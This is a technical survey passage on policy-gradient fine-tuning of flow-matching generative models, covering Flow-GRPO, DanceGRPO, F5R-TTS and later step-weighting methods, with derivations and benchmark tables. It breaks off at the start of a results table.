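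Fine-tuning also weakens the guarantee. The score formula assumes that the velocity equals the conditional mean of $x_1-x_0$, the target of flow-matching training. Policy-gradient updates change the velocity to increase reward without enforcing this equality. After many updates, $-(x+(1-t)v_\theta)/t$ need not be the score of any distribution the model generates, and the fine-tuned model's SDE and ODE samplers can produce different distributions. Classifier-free guidance causes the same problem even before fine-tuning, because the exaggerated velocity it produces is not a conditional mean either. The mismatch matters because both groups train with the SDE but evaluate images generated with an ODE sampler. A KL penalty should limit it by keeping the velocity near its original value.

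### DanceGRPO's version

Xue and colleagues start from the same MDP as DDPO and write the sampler for rectified flow as

$$\mathrm dx=\Big[v-\tfrac12\varepsilon_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t\Big]\mathrm dt+\varepsilon_t\,\mathrm dw.$$

Renaming $\varepsilon_t$ to $\sigma_t$ in this equation gives Flow-GRPO's. Flow-GRPO computes the score from the estimated clean image $\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v$, which leads to the same expression in $x_t$ and $v$.

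Their framework also covers ordinary diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a noising process $\mathrm dx=f_tx\,\mathrm dt+g_t\,\mathrm dw$ they use the family

$$\mathrm dx=\Big[f_tx-\frac{1+\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t\Big]\mathrm dt+\eta_t\,g_t\,\mathrm dw,$$

in which $\eta_t=1$ gives the reverse SDE of Song and colleagues and $\eta_t=0$ gives the probability flow ODE. In the limit of small steps, $\eta_t$ plays the role of DDIM's $\eta$.

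In an appendix, Xue and colleagues work out which diffusion process has the same marginals as a given flow path $x_t=\alpha_tx_0+\beta_tx_1$. Matching the means and variances of the two gives $g_t^2=2\alpha_t\beta_t\,\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dt}(\beta_t/\alpha_t)$, which for the straight path is

$$g_t^2=\frac{2t}{1-t}.$$

This result helps explain Flow-GRPO's schedule, for which Liu and colleagues give no reason. The schedule has the same shape as the noise of the matching diffusion model. Setting $a=\sqrt2$ would reproduce the full reverse SDE and also minimize the per-step KL. Flow-GRPO uses $a=0.7$, which corresponds to $\eta_t\approx0.5$ throughout, or half the standard deviation of ordinary diffusion sampling.

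DanceGRPO instead keeps the noise constant at 0.3. The three schedules compare as follows:

| Noise coefficient | $t=0.9$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse diffusion SDE, $\sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$ | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| Flow-GRPO, $a=0.7$ | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

DanceGRPO explores much less than Flow-GRPO in the early steps and slightly more in the last ones. Its constant noise level also avoids the singularity at $t=1$, but the drift still contains a division by $t$. The multiplier of the predicted noise, $\varepsilon_t^2/2t$, grows from 0.09 at $t=0.5$ to 1.1 at $t=0.04$, the start of the last of 25 equal steps. *Stochastic Interpolants* warns that the same kind of term may cause numerical problems at the data end of the path.

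Xue and colleagues also start all the images for one prompt from the same noise vector. An ODE sampler would then produce identical images, and the group-relative advantage would be zero divided by zero. With the SDE, the images differ only because of the noise drawn during sampling, which is the randomness that the policy gradient can use.

### F5R-TTS: a network that predicts its own uncertainty

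The first application of GRPO to a flow-matching model came a month earlier and did not use an SDE. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, worked on speech synthesis. Their starting point was F5-TTS, a flow-matching model that reads a text aloud in the voice of a short reference recording. They changed its last layer so that it outputs a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a standard deviation $s_\theta$ for the velocity instead of a single value. The training loss becomes the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian. For each coordinate it is

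$$\frac{\big((x_1-x_0)-\mu_\theta(x_t,t)\big)^2}{2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)^2}+\log s_\theta(x_t,t).$$

A larger $s_\theta^2$ reduces the first term's penalty for a large error but increases the second term. The optimal mean is the usual flow-matching velocity, and the optimal $s_\theta^2$ is the variance of the velocities given the latent. Each step then has a Gaussian density over velocities, which is all a policy gradient requires.

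Sampling velocities at random can preserve the marginals without correcting the drift. If the sampler drew $x_1-x_0$ from its true distribution given $x_t$, the step $x_t-h(x_1-x_0)$ would land on the straight line between a data point and its paired noise sample. The latents at $t-h$ would then have the right distribution for any step size. In the example with standard normal data and noise, the velocity at $t=0.5$ has variance 2, so a step of 0.1 adds $0.1^2\times2=0.02$ and takes the variance from 0.5 to the correct 0.52. Real speech does not have independent Gaussian velocities, so this can hold only approximately for F5R-TTS. The noise per step scales with $h$ rather than $\sqrt h$, so exploration decreases as the number of steps grows, as it does in the continuous-time method of Zhao and colleagues.

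Sun and colleagues first trained the modified model from scratch for a million updates on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech. They then ran GRPO for only 1,100 updates on 100 hours. The reward combined a speech recogniser's word error rate with the similarity between the generated voice and the target speaker's. They tested with a different recogniser and a different speaker model, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect quirks of the reward models.

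| Test set | Measure | F5-TTS | With Gaussian output | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (2,020 samples) | Word error rate | 2.10% | 2.01% | 1.48% |
| | Speaker similarity | 0.698 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Hard texts (400) | Word error rate | 11.30% | 11.48% | 10.63% |
| | Speaker similarity | 0.673 | 0.666 | 0.711 |
| Noisy reference (140) | Word error rate | 2.32% | 2.35% | 1.54% |
| | Speaker similarity | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.726 |

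The Gaussian output alone changed little, except to lower speaker similarity slightly, so the improvements come from GRPO. The error rate fell by 30% on the general set but by only 6% on hard texts such as tongue twisters, where speaker similarity rose slightly more. A second run, which used 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings for the first stage, also improved both measures on all three test sets. Its error rate on the general set fell from 1.68% to 1.37%.

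Because the network predicts the standard deviation, reinforcement learning can in principle change how much the policy explores, whereas $\sigma_t$ in an SDE sampler is fixed in advance. But the first stage of training is an obstacle because, as Liu and colleagues point out, predicting a Gaussian for the velocity requires retraining the pretrained model. Their method can start from the published weights of a model like Stable Diffusion 3.5 and change only the sampler.

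## May 2025: what Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO trained and found

Once every sampling step has a Gaussian density, one can train a flow model much as Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both kept DDPO's decision process but changed how the reward becomes a training signal, using GRPO, a method from work on language models.

### GRPO on denoising trajectories

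For each prompt $c$, the current model samples a group of $G$ images and records every latent along the way. The reward function scores only the finished images. Image $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r(x_0^i,c)-\operatorname{mean}_j\,r(x_0^j,c)}{\operatorname{std}_j\,r(x_0^j,c)}.$$

If a prompt asks for four dogs and the four images in a group contain four, three, three and two, the counting reward gives them 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two images with three dogs contribute nothing to the policy gradient, although they are nearly right. If all four images had three dogs, every advantage would be zero and the whole group would contribute nothing.

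Every step of an image's trajectory receives the same advantage, because the denoising MDP's only reward comes at the end and the reward still to come is therefore the same at every step. In the one-dimensional SDE step worked out earlier, the draw $\epsilon=0.8$ had a log-probability gradient of −0.45 with respect to the velocity. If that step belongs to the four-dog image, it contributes $1.41\times(-0.45)=-0.63$ to the update. If it belongs to the two-dog image, it contributes +0.63 and pushes the velocity the other way.

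The full objective averages over images and steps:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(r_t^i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the importance ratio of a single step, clipped as in PPO, and the last term is the per-step KL penalty that DPOK introduced.

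Liu and colleagues chose GRPO over PPO because it saves the memory a value network would use. But GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, is cruder than DPOK's learned one because it doesn't account for whether an image was already turning out well before a given step.

DDPO's running averages for each prompt include rewards from earlier, weaker versions of the model. GRPO's statistics are always current, but computing them requires drawing many images for every prompt.

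### Flow-GRPO's three tasks

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each of three tasks, using LoRA at a resolution of 512 pixels on 24 A800 GPUs. Each group had 24 images from one prompt. During training, the sampler took 10 steps per image with noise level $a=0.7$, so each prompt supplied 240 single-step gradients. Evaluation used the model's default 40 steps.

The first was GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether an image has the requested objects, in the right number, colours and positions. For counting, the reward was the relative-error formula from the dog example. For position and colour, part of the reward was for the right number of objects and the rest was for the right positions or colours. Flow-GRPO generated its training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the objects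 were in a different order. It used more prompts of the kinds the original model handled badly, with seven about position for every five about counting, and none about single objects, which the model already drew correctly 98% of the time.

The second task was writing text in images. GPT-4o composed 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with a given text. The reward was max(0, 1 − N/L), where N is the number of character edits needed to correct the sign and L is the length of the text, so two wrong letters in a ten-letter word give 0.8. The third task used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

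| Measure | Original model | After Flow-GRPO (with KL) |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| – counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| – position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| – colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| – attribute binding (which object has which colour) | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

GPT-4o's image generator scored 0.84 on GenEval at the time, below Flow-GRPO's 0.95. The comparison favours Flow-GRPO, because the same detector supplied the training reward and scored the test, and the test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts. Tests outside these templates are more informative. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 object classes and tested on 20 others, the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different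 objects and relations, the score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.593 to 0.675 for numeracy. It fell slightly for texture, which GenEval does not reward. The model therefore learned something general about counting and placement, but much less than the 0.95 suggests.

Flow-GRPO also trained each model without the KL penalty, and measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks. One measure was DeQA, a model that rates images for distortions and other visual defects. Higher scores mean better images.

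| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

Without the KL penalty, the GenEval model scored just as well on the object detector but produced much worse images, a case of reward hacking. The PickScore model kept its image quality but lost variety, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures in one style. The penalty prevented both problems but required longer training. This is better evidence for DPOK's penalty than Fan and colleagues had. It also counts against the view that a KL term does no more than early stopping, since the penalised models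 reached almost the same task scores with better images. Liu and colleagues still saw reward hacking on some prompts, however. Xue and colleagues dropped the penalty from DanceGRPO because they saw little difference in performance, but their samples show different seeds giving similar images after training.

### Fewer steps, and enough noise

Two of Flow-GRPO's ablations concern the decision process itself. One varied the number of steps, which is the length of an episode. Cutting it from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks, with the same final reward. Liu and colleagues call this *denoising reduction*. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent gain and sometimes slowed learning. (They ran these tests without the KL penalty.)

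Ten-step SDE images have visible defects, but GRPO only needs to know which images in a group are better than the others, and the ranking evidently survives. The formulas for the Gaussian policy suggest why so little is lost. The gradient of one step's log-probability with respect to the velocity is $-k_t\sqrt h\,\epsilon/\sigma_t$. Consider a stretch of sampling time of length $\Delta$, over which $k_t$ and $\sigma_t$ barely change, and a change in velocity that is the same throughout. The stretch contains $\Delta/h$ steps, so the summed gradient has variance

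$$\frac{\Delta}{h}\cdot\frac{k_t^2\,h}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{k_t^2\,\Delta}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The step size cancels out. Ten large steps add as much total noise as forty small ones and give a gradient estimate about as precise, with a quarter of the computation. The argument fails when the steps are so large that the images no longer resemble what the model would normally produce, which fits the result at 5 steps.

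Flow-GRPO's gains clearly carry over to an ODE sampler with 40 steps. This was not obvious beforehand, because Zhao and colleagues had seen a small gain from DDPO shrink when they changed the number of steps, though Flow-GRPO's gains are much larger.

The other ablation varied the noise level $a$ on the text-rendering task. The reward rose slowly at $a=0.1$ and faster as $a$ increased to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Far more noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow learning at 0.1 to a lack of exploration. The factor $k_t/\sigma_t$ in the gradient is also five to six times as large at $a=0.1$ as at 0.7. When the sampler adds little noise, the images in a group differ mainly in their starting noise, which no action controls. Most of the advantage is then unrelated to the actions it multiplies.

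### Other ways to use the same images

To test whether Flow-GRPO's results came from the policy gradient or just from the rewards and fresh images, Liu and colleagues generated groups of the same size and changed only the update rule. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the best image in each group. Reward-weighted regression trained on all of them, weighted by a softmax over the rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs, used the best image as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one. Each method had an offline version, which used images from the original model only, and an online version, which updated the image-generating model every 40 steps.

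Flow-GRPO clearly beat the other methods on both GenEval and PickScore. Online DPO came second on PickScore, ahead of offline DPO. Supervised fine-tuning also improved over time, but reward-weighted regression did not, much as Black and colleagues had found two years earlier.

From each group of 24 images, supervised fine-tuning learns from one and DPO from two. Reward-weighted regression uses all 24, but only with positive weights, while GRPO uses all 24 and gives the bad ones negative weight. The comparison does not fully isolate this difference, because Flow-GRPO always sampled from an up-to-date model, while the other online methods trained on images from a model up to 40 steps old. The Flow-GRPO paper reports a hyperparameter search for online DPO, whose training collapsed when its main parameter was too small.

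### DanceGRPO: more models, and video

Xue and colleagues applied one algorithm to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to the flow models FLUX (images), HunyuanVideo (video from text and, reduced to a single frame, images), and SkyReels-I2V (video from a starting image). They used 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion, 32 for the flow-based image models and SkyReels, and 64 for text-to-video. Each iteration drew 12 images for each of 32 prompts and made four updates, with DDPO's tiny clip range of $10^{-4}$. The sampler took 50 steps for Stable Diffusion and 25 for FLUX and HunyuanVideo.

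The image rewards were HPS-v2.1, a model of human aesthetic preference, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. For video they used two scores from a model called VideoAlign, for visual quality and for motion. They left out its third score, for agreement with the text, because it was unstable. When training used two rewards, they computed a group-relative advantage for each and added the advantages:

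$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_i^k-\mu^k}{\sigma^k}.$$

Adding the raw rewards would have let whichever one varies most decide the ranking.

Xue and colleagues found that giving each image its own starting noise, instead of one shared vector per prompt, made video training unstable and prone to reward hacking, though they illustrate this with a single prompt. To see how a shared start affects the advantage, suppose that one starting vector leads to a reward of about 0.5 and another to about 0.9, and that the noise drawn during sampling adds or subtracts 0.1. A group with both starts has rewards 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The image with reward 0.6 had favourable sampling noise, yet it lies below the mean of 0.7 and gets an advantage of −0.45. In a group that shares the first start, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, and the same image gets +1. The group mean now estimates the expected reward from that starting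 point, which is what a value network would have to learn. Separate starts still give the right gradient on average over many groups, but with more noise. A shared start, however, limits each group to exploring one region of the space of images.

DanceGRPO saves computation differently from Flow-GRPO. It samples all 25 steps but trains on a random 60% of them, so each image needs 15 gradient computations instead of 25. In an ablation with the single-frame HunyuanVideo model, the first 30% of the steps, those nearest to pure noise, contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but training on them alone did worse than training on the whole trajectory.

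DanceGRPO's noise ablation broadly agrees with Flow-GRPO's. Lowering the constant noise level from 0.3 hurt performance considerably, and raising it sometimes made the fine-tuned model produce noisy images. A schedule that decays like DDPM's made no significant difference.

FLUX and HunyuanVideo produce good samples without classifier-free guidance, so Xue and colleagues recommend switching it off during training. Stable Diffusion and SkyReels need guidance, and their training diverged when it updated only the prediction made with the prompt, as it had for Black and colleagues. Training both this prediction and the one made without the prompt doubled the memory use. Reducing the updates per iteration from four to one kept SkyReels training stable.

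The results for images were:

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| – trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| – trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| – trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| – trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

GenEval was not a training reward, so its scores are the most informative. Stable Diffusion gained ten points whichever reward it trained on. FLUX lost ten points when it trained on the HPS aesthetic score alone, but gained about three when the CLIP score was added. Training on HPS alone also gave images an unnatural, oily look.

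HunyuanVideo's visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, while SkyReels' motion score rose by 91%. Xue and colleagues report HunyuanVideo's motion gain as 181%, but the percentage means little because a learned score has no natural zero. Training maximised these scores, so they are not independent evidence of improvement, but human artists also preferred the fine-tuned outputs of FLUX, HunyuanVideo and SkyReels in tests using 200 to 240 prompts per model.

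Xue and colleagues compared methods on Stable Diffusion, training on each reward separately. With HPS as the reward, DanceGRPO reached 0.365, DDPO 0.297 and an online form of DPO 0.241, barely above the original model's 0.239. ReFL, which differentiates the reward model, reached 0.357, so DanceGRPO did at least as well using only the reward's value. They report that on flow models, DDPO's objective always diverged with the SDE sampler, but they do not say which part of the objective was responsible. They list computing advantages separately for each prompt as a difference from DDPO, but the original DDPO also did this, so the version they tested may have been weaker than the original.

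DanceGRPO also reports two smaller experiments. The first replaced the HPS score with 1 if it exceeded 0.28 and 0 otherwise, and the model still learned from this binary reward. If three images out of twelve pass the threshold, those three get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. The second experiment generated up to 256 images per prompt and trained only on the best eight and the worst eight. Learning took fewer iterations, but with 256 images per prompt, each iteration generated 16 times as many images as it trained on.

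### Where these scores stand in 2026

Flow-GRPO's set-up has become a common test bed. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) copied its base model, LoRA size, group size and ten sampling steps for a direct comparison. In September 2026, *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) listed GenEval scores for several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO scored 0.69 after 2,000 training steps and 0.92 after 4,800. Four newer methods, including SGA-Flow-GRPO, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 after 1,700 to 3,000 steps. Progress since 2025 has therefore been mostly in speed, at least on this benchmark. Without classifier-free guidance, a version of Flow-GRPO scored 0.84 and the original model 0.27, so the model can evidently learn much of what guidance does for it.

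Scores for the same method depend heavily on when training stops. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) compares its own score of 0.87, after 400 GPU-hours, with a score of 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, labeled "from paper". The final score in the Flow-GRPO paper is 0.95, so the 0.72 presumably comes from an earlier point in training.

*EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generation without retraining, also calls GenEval substantially saturated. It reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the paper's own images that GenEval's detector had marked wrong and judged 190 of them (84%) to be right. The audit did not cover images marked right, so it cannot give the detector's overall error rate. But if most of the remaining failures are the detector's mistakes, the difference between scores of 0.92 and 0.95 may reflect how well a model has adapted to the detector.

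Flow-GRPO also did worse in broader tests. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards at once, and its best variant beat Flow-GRPO on all seven reported measures.

Flow-GRPO is still in practical use. verl-omni, a library for training generative models, implements it, and the library's May 2026 documentation gives an example for the image model Qwen-Image on four GPUs. The example draws 16 images for each of 32 prompts and computes gradients for a window of only two steps per image. By March 2026, Liu, He and Li had counted more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. A main theme of their survey is that giving every step the same advantage is a weakness, because early steps fix an image's layout and late steps fix its details.

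## From mid-2025: treating denoising steps unequally

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every step of a trajectory the same advantage, although the steps do different work. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* explains why by splitting an image into patterns of different spatial frequency $k$, from broad shapes to fine texture. In natural images the power of these patterns falls roughly as $1/|k|^\alpha$, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. On the straight path the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

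$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k)=\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac1{|k|^\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha=2$ and the units are chosen so that a clean pattern with $k=1$ has the same power as the noise, that pattern reaches a ratio of 1 at $t=0.5$, while a pattern nine times as fine reaches it only at $t=0.1$. The sampler therefore determines the layout early and the texture late.

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step affects the reward. It used the ODE sampler at every step except one, where it added noise, and recorded how much PickScore varied within groups of 24 images, for 200 prompts. The standard deviation was highest when the noise was added at one of the first three steps, and close to zero when it was added at one of the last three.

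Training on only the final reward can also reinforce a bad step. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the latent after each SDE step, finished the image with the ODE sampler and scored it. The scores rose and fell repeatedly along a trajectory. In some trajectories, a step lowered the score but the final image still scored well, so Flow-GRPO reinforced that step.

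Such errors average out of the policy gradient over enough samples, because the noise drawn at other steps is independent of the noise at this one. But the variation from other steps can be much larger than this step's own effect. If an early step changes the reward by a standard deviation of 1 and a late step, independently, by 0.1, about 99% of the variance in the late step's advantage comes from the early step.

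### The steps differ in scale

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, as the per-step KL formula showed, the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. He and colleagues found a related imbalance in the policy gradient. The log-probability gradient with respect to the velocity has size $(1/a+a/2)\sqrt{h(1-t)/t}$ per unit of noise drawn, so it is nine times as large at $t=0.1$. For $a=0.7$ and $h=0.1$ the values are:

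| Quantity | $t=0.9$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise added | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Log-probability gradient per unit of noise | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| KL for a velocity change of 0.1 | 0.00018 | 0.0016 | 0.014 |

The late steps add the least noise and barely affect the image, yet they contribute the largest gradients.

### Noise at only some steps

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used the SDE sampler for a short window of steps and the ODE sampler for the rest. The two can be mixed because they have the same marginal distributions, apart from errors due to finite steps and an imperfect score. Only the steps inside the window have a Gaussian density, so only they enter the importance ratios and the policy gradient. The window covers four of 25 steps, starting with the noisiest, and moves one step towards the finished image after every 25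 training iterations.

The ODE steps use the same network, so a weight update changes them too. The full gradient of the expected reward would include this effect, but MixGRPO omits it because computing it would require the derivative of the reward, which a black-box reward doesn't provide. A moving window reduces the problem because more of the steps are noisy and trainable at some point.

Li and colleagues compared MixGRPO with DanceGRPO on FLUX. They also ran DanceGRPO with only four trained steps, so that both methods computed the same number of gradients:

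| Method | Steps with noise | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | – | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO, four random steps | 25 | 4 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| DanceGRPO, first four steps | 25 | 4 | 150 | 0.333 | 1.235 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 4 | about 150 | 0.367 | 1.629 |

The last three rows are the most informative. When DanceGRPO trains on four steps, the noise at the other 21 still changes the reward, so some of the variation in reward doesn't come from the steps being trained. MixGRPO removes that noise. It also gives the reward model cleaner images to judge, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change helps. The scores in these rows come from reward models that were also used in training, but MixGRPO did better on independent measures too. When trained only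 on HPS and the CLIP score, it reached an ImageReward of 1.416, against 1.314 for DanceGRPO.

Moving the window mattered less than having one. A window frozen at the first four steps reached an ImageReward of 1.580, and one placed at random in each iteration reached 1.513. A moving one-step window matched the moving four-step window on ImageReward (1.629) and came close on HPS (0.359), but did clearly worse on UnifiedReward, a third reward model. Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs for these comparisons, so the small differences may be due to chance. Flow-GRPO-Fast, a later variant from the Flow-GRPO developers, also confines noise and training to one or two steps per trajectory.

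Sampling still takes 25 network evaluations per image, and once training needs little computation, sampling needs more than training does. The ODE steps need no probability density, so a faster solver can replace Euler's method. Li and colleagues used a second-order solver only after the window, because they found that when they used it before the window, the noise in the window amplified the solver's errors and spoiled the images. With a frozen window and eight evaluations per image, an iteration took 83 seconds, and ImageReward still reached 1.624.

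Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, chose the noisy steps by their entropy. For a Gaussian step in $d$ dimensions this is

$$H(t)=\frac d2\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2h\big),$$

so a high-entropy step is simply one that adds a lot of noise. They trained FLUX with 16 sampling steps and the HPS reward, and varied which steps they trained:

| Steps trained | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
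| None (FLUX before training) | 0.311 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 1.169 |

Training on only the first half of the denoising steps worked better than training on all of them and used less compute. Training on only the last eight steps still achieved more than half of the best run's gain in HPS, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their finding when they call the second half largely uninformative.

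E-GRPO also merges several low-entropy steps into one long SDE step. At $t=0.5$, for example, a step of 1/16 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.175 (for $a=0.7$), while a merged step three times as long adds 0.303. Three separate SDE steps would add a similar total, but the reward would depend on three draws instead of one. The algorithm merges just enough steps to pass a fixed entropy threshold. This adaptive rule scored higher on HPS than always merging two steps (0.382), four (0.374) or six (0.337). Each selected step gets its own group of images, which differ only in the noise drawn at that step.

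Tong and colleagues found a limit to this narrowing. Their method, TP-GRPO, normally adds noise at all ten sampling steps. Cutting this to eight improved the reward and shortened training, but cutting it to four made performance drop sharply. They think the narrow window missed important late steps. MixGRPO's moving window does reach later steps, but that can't fully explain why its narrow window works, because a frozen window worked nearly as well. The experiments also differ in the base model, the number of sampling steps and how they compute advantages. A four-step window is therefore not a safe default for every method.

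### Comparing branches from one latent

TempFlow-GRPO, which first appeared in August 2025, bases its training method on measuring reward spread at each step. To train step $k$, it follows the ODE from a starting noise vector to that step, takes several different SDE steps from the same latent, and finishes each branch with the ODE. Any difference in reward between the branches comes from the noise at step $k$, whereas in Flow-GRPO a single reward reflects the noise at every step. It repeats this for each step, using four starting vectors with six branches each, and computes advantages only among branches with the same starting vector.

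Branching alone does not give each step a suitable weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let $s=\sigma_t\sqrt h$ be the standard deviation of the added noise. For small noise the reward is approximately linear:

$$R\approx R_0+s\,\epsilon^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the final reward with respect to the latent after the step. Within a large group, the mean is $R_0$ and the standard deviation is $s\|g\|$, so

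$$\hat A=\frac{s\,\epsilon^\top g}{s\,\|g\|}=\frac{\epsilon^\top g}{\|g\|}.$$

The noise scale cancels, so a late step whose branches look almost identical gets advantages as large as those of an early step whose branches show different scenes. The late step also has the larger log-probability gradient, so it dominates the update.

He and colleagues therefore multiply each step's loss by $s$, rescaled so that the weights average 1. For Flow-GRPO's schedule the weighted gradient has size

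$$\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)\sqrt{\frac{h(1-t)}t}\;\times\;a\sqrt{\frac{t\,h}{1-t}}=\left(1+\frac{a^2}2\right)h,$$

which is the same for all steps of equal length. In the table above, the products of the first two rows are all about 0.12. Many samplers use unequal steps, however. They replace evenly spaced times $\hat t$ with $t=s'\hat t/(1+(s'-1)\hat t)$, which concentrates steps at high noise. With $s'=3$ and ten steps, the first step has length 0.036 and the last 0.25, so late steps still count for more after the weighting.

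On GenEval, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.95 in about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600. He et al. credit the weighting, the simplest component, with the largest gain, from 0.82 to 0.92 at 1,200 steps. They credit branching with a gain of about 0.05 and grouping by starting noise with about 0.02.

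Other groups have had mixed results with TempFlow-GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on FLUX, it did well when HPS was the only reward (0.382, close to E-GRPO's 0.391). When they added the CLIP score as a second reward, its HPS score was 0.310, no better than the original model's. They do not explain the failure, which may come from their settings. Tong and colleagues tested branching without the weighting on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Task scores rose slightly but image quality fell, as one might expect if unweighted late steps dominate the updates.

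### Rewarding the gain from each step

Another approach is to reward each step by how much it improved the expected result. TP-GRPO finishes every intermediate latent with the ODE and scores the resulting image. A step's reward is the score after it minus the score before it. Tong and colleagues credit the idea partly to *DenseGRPO*, discussed later with noise levels.

Suppose the score is 0.50 before any SDE step and 0.45, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.70 after each of four SDE steps. The rewards for the steps are then −0.05, +0.02, +0.13 and +0.10, which add up to the total improvement of 0.20. Flow-GRPO would give all four steps the same credit, including the first, which lowered the score.

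In reinforcement-learning terms, the score of the completed image is an estimate of the latent's value $V(x_t)$, which DPOK trained a separate network to predict. If $V$ were exactly the expected final reward, the gain $V(x_{t-h})-V(x_t)$ would be the step's advantage. Tong and colleagues justify their estimate by calling the ODE result a statistical average of the possible SDE results, but equal marginals don't guarantee this. In the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, the ODE always takes a latent of 0.25 at $t=0.5$ to +1, while the full reverse SDE takes it to −1 in 27% of runs. If +1 earned a reward of 1 and −1 earned 0, the ODE estimate would be 1 and the true expected reward would be 0.73.

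TP-GRPO makes an exception for *turning points*, steps at which the score starts to move in the trajectory's overall direction after moving against it. The second step in the example is a turning point because the score had just fallen and then began to rise. It receives the final score minus the score before the step, $0.70-0.45=+0.25$, instead of its own gain of +0.02. This is meant to credit a step for improvements it makes possible later. The final reward minus $V(x_t)$ is also a valid, though noisier, estimate of the advantage, but choosing it only after seeing the outcome biases the estimate and generally gives turning points more weight. A stricter version of the rule makes the exception only when the score ends up further in the same direction after the step, so the replacement reward is always larger than the step's own gain.

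Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Flow-GRPO's three tasks and reran the competing methods themselves. Each cell gives the task score, followed in brackets by DeQA, the image-quality score, on DrawBench prompts:

| Method | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
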